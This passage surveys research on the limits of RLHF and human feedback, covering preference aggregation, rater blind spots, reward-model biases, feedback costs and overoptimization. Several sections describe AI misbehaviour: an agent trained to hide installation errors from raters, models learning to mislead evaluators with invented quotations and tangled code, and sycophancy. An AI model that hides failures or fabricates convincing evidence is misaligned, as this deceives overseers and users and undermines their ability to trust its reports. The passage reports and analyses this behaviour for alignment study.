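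A developer could also choose a voting rule deliberately instead of getting the Borda count by default. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, on average. In the three-answer example, it picks A whether or not C is included. But it doesn't account for how much each person gains or loses. If 60% of people gain 1 unit from a harmful answer and 40% lose 10, and everyone votes for the answer that suits them, it still picks the harmful answer.

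Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much benefit such methods can lose. They define distortion as the highest average benefit any permitted model could give users, divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with a number k for how reliably they pick the answer that benefits them more. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with optimization strength.)

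If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

The bound is 1.08 at k = 1, about 2.5 at k = 5 and about 5 at k = 10. It rises with k because people who always pick the better answer reveal nothing about how much better it is.

An example with k = 5 shows why more data can't help. Suppose a fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from the others, while the rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. When A is paired with another answer, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. Even with unlimited comparisons, A therefore appears about as good as the others, although its average benefit is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

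Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion in every setting that Gölz and colleagues consider. RLHF does worse. Its distortion at k = 5 could be as high as 6.4 without the penalty for diverging from the base policy, and it can grow exponentially with k when there is a limit on how far the model may diverge. Exponential growth occurs when most comparisons involve an answer that the model will hardly ever give. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers the model has to choose between. Collecting comparisons of the current model's own answers might avoid this, but this is an open question.

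These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure how close real users come to them. The proof also does not rule out better results when each person makes several comparisons, since a method could then look for patterns in each person's choices.

### Different answers for different people

If a developer can identify the users who would lose 10 units from answer A, it can give them B and everyone else A. Compared with giving everyone B, this has an average effect of +0.6 and harms nobody.

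In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show how to do this when users belong to several overlapping groups. Their method trains one model that takes group membership into account, and it guarantees every group what Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning it got about 78% of the benefit that the best single policy for that group would have provided. With the new method, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, or about 93%.

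Choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all the answers a language model could write. The accuracy of the guarantee also depends on how many comparisons come from each group, so a group that makes up 1% of users requires ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%. And the developer has to know who belongs to which group, which may mean collecting information about race, religion or health.

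Adjusting a model to each user may also help some groups more than others. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) used PRISM to compare several ways of matching a model to each user's tolerance for toxic language. Most methods improved the match for most racial groups, but the best method differed by group, and one made the match worse for users of mixed race. These differences are tentative because the groups varied in size and the study inferred users' tolerance from automatic toxicity scores.

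Personalization is the wrong remedy when an answer affects people other than the user. Two users may disagree about whether an assistant should help with a harassment campaign, but the person being harassed has an interest in the answer too. A model that adapts to each user can also learn which users reward flattery or manipulation, as the simulated assistants did with gullible users.

### Weighting raters by reliability

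The remedies above treat disagreement as information about people, but *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) treats it mainly as a sign that some raters are unreliable. Its method first guesses the correct label for each comparison, then estimates how often each rater gives that label, and then revises the guesses by giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

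The method also adjusts how much each comparison counts in training. A 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable raters gets a weight only slightly above one half, while a 5-to-0 vote can get a weight close to 1. Many developers treat the two votes the same. Huang and colleagues report that their method does better than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

The method assumes that each comparison has a true preference, which raters report more or less accurately. The paper states this assumption openly and describes it as a statistical device that isn't meant to force a single correct answer. The assumption is sound for factual questions, where the method has a clear advantage over a simple majority vote because two careful raters can outweigh three careless ones.

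On questions of value, the same procedure can discount a minority's views. Suppose 40% of raters consistently object to a kind of joke that the other 60% enjoy. The method will tend to treat the majority's choice as correct and the objectors as inaccurate, which reduces their weight and makes the majority's choice look more certain in the next round. Their votes on unrelated questions could also count for less, because each rater's reliability estimate covers all of their comparisons. A developer would therefore need to separate factual comparisons from contested ones before using the method, and can't do that from the votes alone.

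## Errors and harms that raters cannot see

Raters can judge only what they detect, so an answer with a hidden fault gets the same rating as a sound answer that looks just like it. Giving careful raters more weight doesn't help when they miss the fault too.

### Four reasons for missing a harm

Some raters lack the expertise to notice an error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens only files inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This works for ordinary files, but it also accepts everything in a folder called /safedir_private. A security specialist would probably notice the flaw, while someone who writes only simple scripts could easily approve the code.

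Some raters know enough to recognize an error but lack the time to find it. If an assistant summarizes a 40-page lease and leaves out the clause that lets the landlord raise the rent every month, anyone who has read the lease will object. A rater with three minutes can't read the lease, so they will judge the summary by how clear it is.

Sometimes the rater can't access the facts needed to judge a response. For example, an assistant may report that it has backed up a user's photos when the upload failed. The rater can't see the server, and the message looks the same whether or not the upload succeeded.

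The harm may also come later or fall on someone else. A gardener asks how to get rid of aphids, and the assistant recommends spraying an insecticide while the plants are in flower. The aphids die and the gardener clicks thumbs-up, but the spray also kills a neighbor's bees.

Raters can't see harm that hasn't happened yet, even if a company hires security specialists, pays raters to read the whole lease and lets them look at the server.

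Raters don't have to catch every error for training to work. Suppose one answer is right and another is wrong but better written. Everyone who notices the error picks the right answer, and 70% of those who miss it pick the wrong one. If raters notice the error with probability d,

share who pick the wrong answer = 0.7 × (1 − d)

The wrong answer wins fewer than half of comparisons once d, the share of raters who notice the error, is above about 29%. If only 20% notice, it wins 56%. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the wrong one 77% of the time after training at β = 5.

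Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find without creating any new ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an obvious error and another 10% contain a hidden one. If training removes all answers with obvious errors, the error rate falls from 20% to about 11%, but raters who used to catch half of the wrong answers now catch none of those that remain.

### Confident wording and factual errors

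People are less likely to notice a mistake in an answer that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some answers, the models were given an instruction, hidden from raters, to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

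| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the authoritative answers were the most accurate.

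The instructions told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have done much fact-checking. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Wording doesn't always matter, since telling the models to use long words and technical terms had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

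A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and their scores correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive the answers sounded. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that raters reward the tone itself. If they do, their ratings could add to the overconfidence that preference training can produce even without human raters.

Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed people answers to a different prompt. Raters correctly called them irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although being off-topic does not make an answer less accurate. A bad first impression seems to have influenced the other judgments, and a good one could hide errors in the same way.

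### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for similar biases in five public reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to multiple-choice questions. When both versions were wrong, every reward model scored the one without the hedge higher. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

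Sycophancy also persisted. The researchers kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

Older reward models tend to score long answers higher, and developers have curated their training data to prevent this. This correction can go too far. On school math problems, several newer models penalize length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

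Fein and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require retraining. They run the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in, say, the hedge, and average the difference in the model's internal activations. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p before computing the score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

The repair reduced the biases against hedging, for or against longer answers, and toward answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%. But the repair failed for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users who were wrong also weakened agreement with users who were right. The reward models apparently use much the same internal signal for both.

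Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when a developer penalizes length, the model may learn to score well through other features instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Developers should therefore measure both again after adding a length penalty.

These tests show what the reward models favor, but not whether the biases come from human raters. They also mostly use questions with known answers. It is much harder to tell whether a reward model is biased on open-ended questions, where preference data matter most.

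### Rewarding a hidden failure

Feedback from a rater who cannot see the facts can reward a model for hiding them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of it. If the CUDA installation fails, the log then looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

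The drivers are worth 1 point. A working CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5, with a further penalty r if the agent hides the failure. If r = 5 and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, the rater's estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Rater's estimate |
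|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error reported | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −9 | −1 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Nothing | 1 | −1 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome, yet the rater scores it 3 points higher than a reported failure. If the installation works half the time, an agent that reports errors is worth 3.5 points on average, and the rater estimates this correctly. An agent that hides errors is worth 1 point on average, but the rater scores it at 5, so RLHF favors hiding errors.

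More generally, hiding a failure gets a higher rating than reporting it whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 5, that threshold is 50%. If the rater minds a hidden failure only slightly more than a reported one, with r = 1, the threshold rises to 83%.

Making raters more suspicious can backfire. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only 20% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater's suspicion that it is hiding something is 60%. Stopping is worth 1 point but appears to the rater to be worth −5. Trying to install CUDA and reporting the result is worth −1, and the rater scores it correctly. Training then favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the rater scores the attempt higher than stopping.

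Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which the trained agent appears to perform better than the best possible agent and the rater overestimates its performance by more on average. In the second, overjustification, the trained agent performs worse than the best possible agent, and the rater underestimates its performance by less. Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the best behavior doesn't look best to the rater and training selects something worse. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who sees the same log whenever the same thing happens.

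If a developer knew exactly what raters saw and believed, it could correct for some of what they miss. In four simulated tests, the researchers' correction found the best behavior three times, and standard RLHF never found it. But these were toy problems, and the researchers had chosen the rater's beliefs. Even with perfect knowledge of those beliefs, a developer may not be able to infer everything the rater cares about. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so ratings of successful installations can't show whether the rater cares about the difference.

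The easier remedy is to show raters the error messages. That works for a short installation, but an agent may produce thousands of lines of logs, more than a rater has time to read.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

The installation example shows an incentive to mislead raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) is the best-known attempt to test whether language models act on this incentive. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about stories and one to write programs, and had people judge their output before and after RLHF.

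In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story but had only three minutes to judge whether the model was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

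For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

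| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The usually cited increases, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programs, are percentage points from the first column, which covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved more answers overall after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

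Wen and colleagues also examined how the models misled people. The reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort does not explain their errors. Some of the increase in evaluators' errors on programs may have come from the model making fewer of the common mistakes they looked for first, leaving mistakes that were harder to find.

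*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) concludes that much of the effect may instead come from faults in the training setup. Carroll had also worked on the experiment with simulated gullible users, so the challenge did not come from someone who doubted the general danger.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the code for the reading task, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The code had cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. Because the trained model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model had no way to check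 it, training could reward almost nothing except how persuasive the argument was.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, and did not repeat the human study. They also tested Llama 3.1 with the original faults put back. Its accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. Restoring the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. But the test is evidence against their claim that the two faults entirely explain the original behavior, because the newer model had the same faults and behaved differently. The test also doesn't show that the newer model was harmless. If its reward rose while its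 accuracy stayed near chance, people might still have found its wrong answers more convincing.

The programming task had milder versions of the same faults. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. Nobody has published a rerun without those limits.

The original authors replied that common training software shortens texts too, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still describe the result as unintended deception but accept that others may classify it differently. Their reason for withholding the story is not very convincing, because the evaluators in their own study could consult it, if only for three minutes. Chandna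 and colleagues also point out that the paper doesn't mention these choices.

The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these models after training. But they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a competent developer would try to give the model the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment shows what a model may learn when it can't find the correct answer and the reward can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and think the risk is plausible, especially for future models.

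### Giving raters help

Developers can also train a model to help raters find errors. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on possible problems. In the /safedir example, its comments identified the path check as insecure.

Training a critic with human feedback requires raters who can judge its critiques. OpenAI therefore had contractors add subtle bugs to programs and describe them. The same contractors then rated critiques of those programs, so they already knew at least one problem that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings and used ordinary RLHF for the rest of the training.

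CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into programs than contractors reviewing the programs themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each one. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

OpenAI also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of them not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. A wrong critique that persuaded the reviewer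 would also have counted as a success.

In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not think the critique had found such a serious problem. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, but they raised more false alarms than contractors working without it.

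False alarms matter because most answers may have no serious errors. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error and an unaided rater catches 3 of them, which leaves 7 wrong labels. A critic flags 8 of the 10 bad answers but also 20 of the 90 good ones. If the rater believes every flag, the 2 missed errors and 20 false alarms produce 22 wrong labels. The critic reduces the total below 7 only if the rater dismisses more than 15 of the 20 false alarms. A developer might still accept more wrong labels if the errors it would otherwise miss are dangerous enough.

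The critic did not significantly help contractors judge the hardest programs. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running the code. That critic was an early model, and a current one would probably do better. But the models that write the programs have also improved, and their mistakes may be harder to find.

OpenAI did not train an assistant on ratings made with the critic's help, so the study doesn't show that better error detection leads to a better assistant. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce biases. If every rater uses the same critic, they may all make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't correct it.

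*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied how a model's suggestions affect people's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong. People answered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing its suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the suggestions did not measurably reduce accuracy, which rose by 5.3 points, possibly by chance. Still, people adopted the model's suggestions 61% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right.

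*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found clearer damage among raters checking facts. Raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the examples the model had got wrong. A detailed explanation can thus worsen a rater's judgment, much as an assertive answer can.

One possible solution is debate, in which two models argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides between them. In the fact-checking study, showing people two conflicting verdicts seemed to keep them from trusting the model too much. But it didn't make them more accurate when the model was right, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored the debate.

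In earlier experiments, people judged better after a debate than after consulting a single model, but the single model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A model that is free to give its best answer is much harder to beat. In two experiments with human judges, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for the kinds of help it tested. According to the paper, no known published test had shown debate or any similar method to be better than simply consulting a modern model.

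None of these trials measured harm that appears later or affects other people. A critic could point out a known harm to a rater, such as an insecticide killing bees, but it couldn't predict whether a particular user who stops taking an antidepressant will relapse.

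## What human feedback costs and what it leaves uncovered

Even a rater with a good critic, plenty of time and access to the facts can judge only the conversations they are paid to read. Developers can afford human judgment on only a tiny share of what an assistant writes, so they have to choose which answers raters see.

### The price of one judgment

Most of the cost of human feedback is paying people to read. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people on the crowdwork platform Prolific £9 an hour, about $12, to label TikTok comments for hate speech. The 5,000 labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. A quarter of that was the platform's fee, and the rest paid for about 19 seconds of work per comment.

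Comparing two chatbot answers takes far longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, contractors spent about 50 minutes looking for bugs in each program. The table shows what these tasks would cost in pay alone at $12 an hour and at $100 an hour, an assumed rate for a specialist such as a doctor.

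| Task | Time | At $12 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short comment | 19 seconds | $0.06 | $0.52 |
| Compare two long answers | 419 seconds | $1.40 | $11.64 |
| Find the bugs in a program | 50 minutes | $10 | $83 |

A usable judgment costs more than this, because the developer also pays for recruitment and checking, often wants several raters per item, and throws some of the work away:

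cost = time × hourly pay × (1 + overhead) × raters per item / share of items kept

Suppose three people judge each pair, the developer keeps 90% of the results, and overhead adds a third to the cost, as Prolific's fee did. Comparing two long answers would then cost about $6 with ordinary raters and $52 with specialists.

Published prices for human feedback are scarce and rough. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 per human-labeled example. They divided the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project spent on crowdworkers by the number of examples, which gives $1.30 to $1.55. The estimate covers only labor, and the crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful answers, which is a different job from ordinary rating.

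Contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. A year later, Meta reported more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. At $1.30 each, a million comparisons cost $1.3 million, a small sum for a company of Meta's size, but at $52 each they cost $52 million. Large developers can therefore buy ordinary judgments in bulk but have reason to ration specialists.

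OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians contributed to the company's mental health work, and that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. The company did not publish their fees. Experts may notice things that other raters miss, but they still disagree on hard cases. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed on which answer was better.

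One way to save money is to collect more feedback on answers the rater has already read. In the study with the seven-minute comparisons, raters needed only 9% more time to also mark the passages they liked and disliked. The researchers turned each disliked passage into an additional synthetic pair, which raised the yield per comparison from one pair to about ten. But all ten concern the same two answers, so the method doesn't widen the range of conversations that people have checked.

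### Rare harms in a random sample

Suppose an assistant gives a seriously harmful answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce 10,000 such answers daily, but a million comparisons drawn at random would contain only about 10. At $1.30 per comparison, the developer would pay about $130,000 for each case it finds, or $130 million for 1,000 cases. A random sample as large as InstructGPT's set of 33,000 prompts would probably contain none.

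Ten cases also have little influence on a reward model. If the model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy on the million comparisons falls by 0.001 percentage points, which no developer would notice.

A reward model doesn't need an example of every harm, because it can generalize. If raters have marked down instructions for making one poison, the model will probably score instructions for another poison poorly too. This is less likely to work for harms that resemble good responses, such as warm encouragement of a delusion, which looks a lot like the encouragement raters reward elsewhere.

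Human feedback covers long conversations particularly poorly because they take longer to read, so a fixed budget covers fewer of them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect this tradeoff to make RLHF less effective in long conversations. Microsoft said Bing's chatbot became confused in such conversations.

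### How often ChatGPT's users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unusual attachment to the chatbot. The last column uses OpenAI's message rates to estimate how many such messages a random sample would contain.

| Possible sign | Users in a week | Messages | In a million random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 100 |
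| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 300 |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

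These rates measure how often users show distress, and bad answers are rarer. A million random messages would contain 500 with signs that the user might be suicidal. If 2% of the replies to those 500 were harmful (an invented figure), the million messages would include only 10 such replies.

Finding such messages is difficult. If 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would read about 12 messages for each real case. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives and that its estimates may change materially. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

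### Choosing what raters see

Developers can find harmful answers more cheaply by concentrating on cases that are likely to go wrong, as in red teaming, where people deliberately try to provoke bad answers. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt costs $1.50, finding 1,000 harmful answers costs $15,000, compared with $130 million by random sampling.

OpenAI did something similar for mental health. It built sets of more than 1,000 conversations on each topic, chosen because they were likely to elicit bad answers, and scored the replies automatically. On suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. On psychosis, mania and related emergencies, the figure rose from 27% to 92%.

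OpenAI points out that those percentages don't apply to ordinary use because the cases were unusually hard. It estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80% less common in actual traffic. It did not publish the starting rate, so the number of bad replies that remain is unknown.

Red teamers find only the harms they think to look for. A team that spends a month asking for weapon recipes won't learn that the model applauds users who stop taking their medication. Before the sycophantic update of April 2025, the safety tests that could block a ChatGPT launch mostly concerned malicious users. Six months after the update, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests. Some harms are hard to simulate even when testers think of them, such as a dependence that develops over a year of daily conversations.

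Another approach is to pay for the comparisons that are likely to be most informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the chance that raters prefer one answer is P, the information in one comparison is proportional to P × (1 − P). An even match is therefore about 25 times as informative as one in which the reward model gives one answer a 99% chance of being preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) extends this approach to choosing raters, since some are more reliable than others.

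This spends the labeling budget on comparisons the reward model is uncertain about. It does not help catch harmful responses that the reward model confidently scores as helpful, because those comparisons are not sent to raters. It also favors close calls, where raters are most likely to contradict themselves.

Random samples can reveal a harm that nobody imagined, but they will rarely contain it, so a sensible budget covers both random sampling and searches for specific harms. User complaints are a cheap supplement. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics because users had complained about GPT-5.1's tone, and it included goblins in the check because one researcher had happened to notice a few mentions of them. But people complain about answers that annoy them, and a user whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may like the answer and not complain.

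### When the score rises and quality falls

Scarce data also limits how far a developer can train a model to raise its reward model score before overoptimization begins, when the score keeps rising but true quality falls.

Moderate training can improve the typical answer while the reward model's error on a rare answer stays almost invisible, and stronger training can then ruin the result. Suppose the base policy gives a terrible answer once in 100,000 tries, and the reward model, trained on almost nothing like it, mistakenly scores it 3 points above the alternatives. Training at β = 2 makes that answer 400 times as common, but that is still only 0.4% of answers. Stronger training, at β = 5, raises its share to 97%.

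Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard, treating its scores as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

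The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimized kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

true quality = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and quality is zero at the start. The constant a reflects how much the model gains from following the score, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors eat into that gain. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not optimization strength.) Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails for very small d.

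Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.35, quality peaks at 2.2 when the divergence is about 41, so the developer can train to about twice the divergence before quality declines. For any values of a and b, quality returns to its starting level when the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

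Best-of-N selection followed a slightly different formula, d × (a − b × d). The researchers fitted it to data with N up to 1,000 and then used it to correctly predict the results for N up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave a higher gold score and less overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, so a developer can't make up for a small dataset by reusing it. The KL penalty, meant to restrain training, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the best gold score reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

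The gold standard leaves out human raters' fatigue and inconsistency, and its judgments are correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures only how far a reward model departs from the gold standard's judgments. If human raters prefer flattery or miss a hidden bug, that is an additional error, and even a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would reproduce it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found broadly the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The same formula fitted well when they used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

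Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In simplified form, with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence,

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln M))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers. When K is the smaller quantity, the developer could gain by training harder. When ln M is smaller, further training can't help and risks overoptimization. The safe amount of training therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data.

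Returns from collecting more comparisons diminish quickly. Going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the largest possible gain by about 22%, but at $1.30 each, it raises the cost from $1.3 million to $1.3 billion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. The labels again came from a model, not from people. The rule also describes average quality, and a modest average gain could include a large improvement on some rare and dangerous kind of request.

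Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on real human comparisons of summaries, and had another model judge its summaries against reference summaries. Qwen's summaries won 41% of the time before training, but only 20% after training on 230 comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons, worth $7,800, to return to the starting level. With 12,000, the summaries won 53% of the time. The researchers suspect that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could hardly summarize before training, showed no such dip.

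### What the work does to raters

Human judgment is cheap partly because the people who provide it are paid low wages. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described about three dozen people in Kenya who labeled text for OpenAI from November 2021. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. They labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, rather than comparing chatbot answers. Their labels were used to train a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

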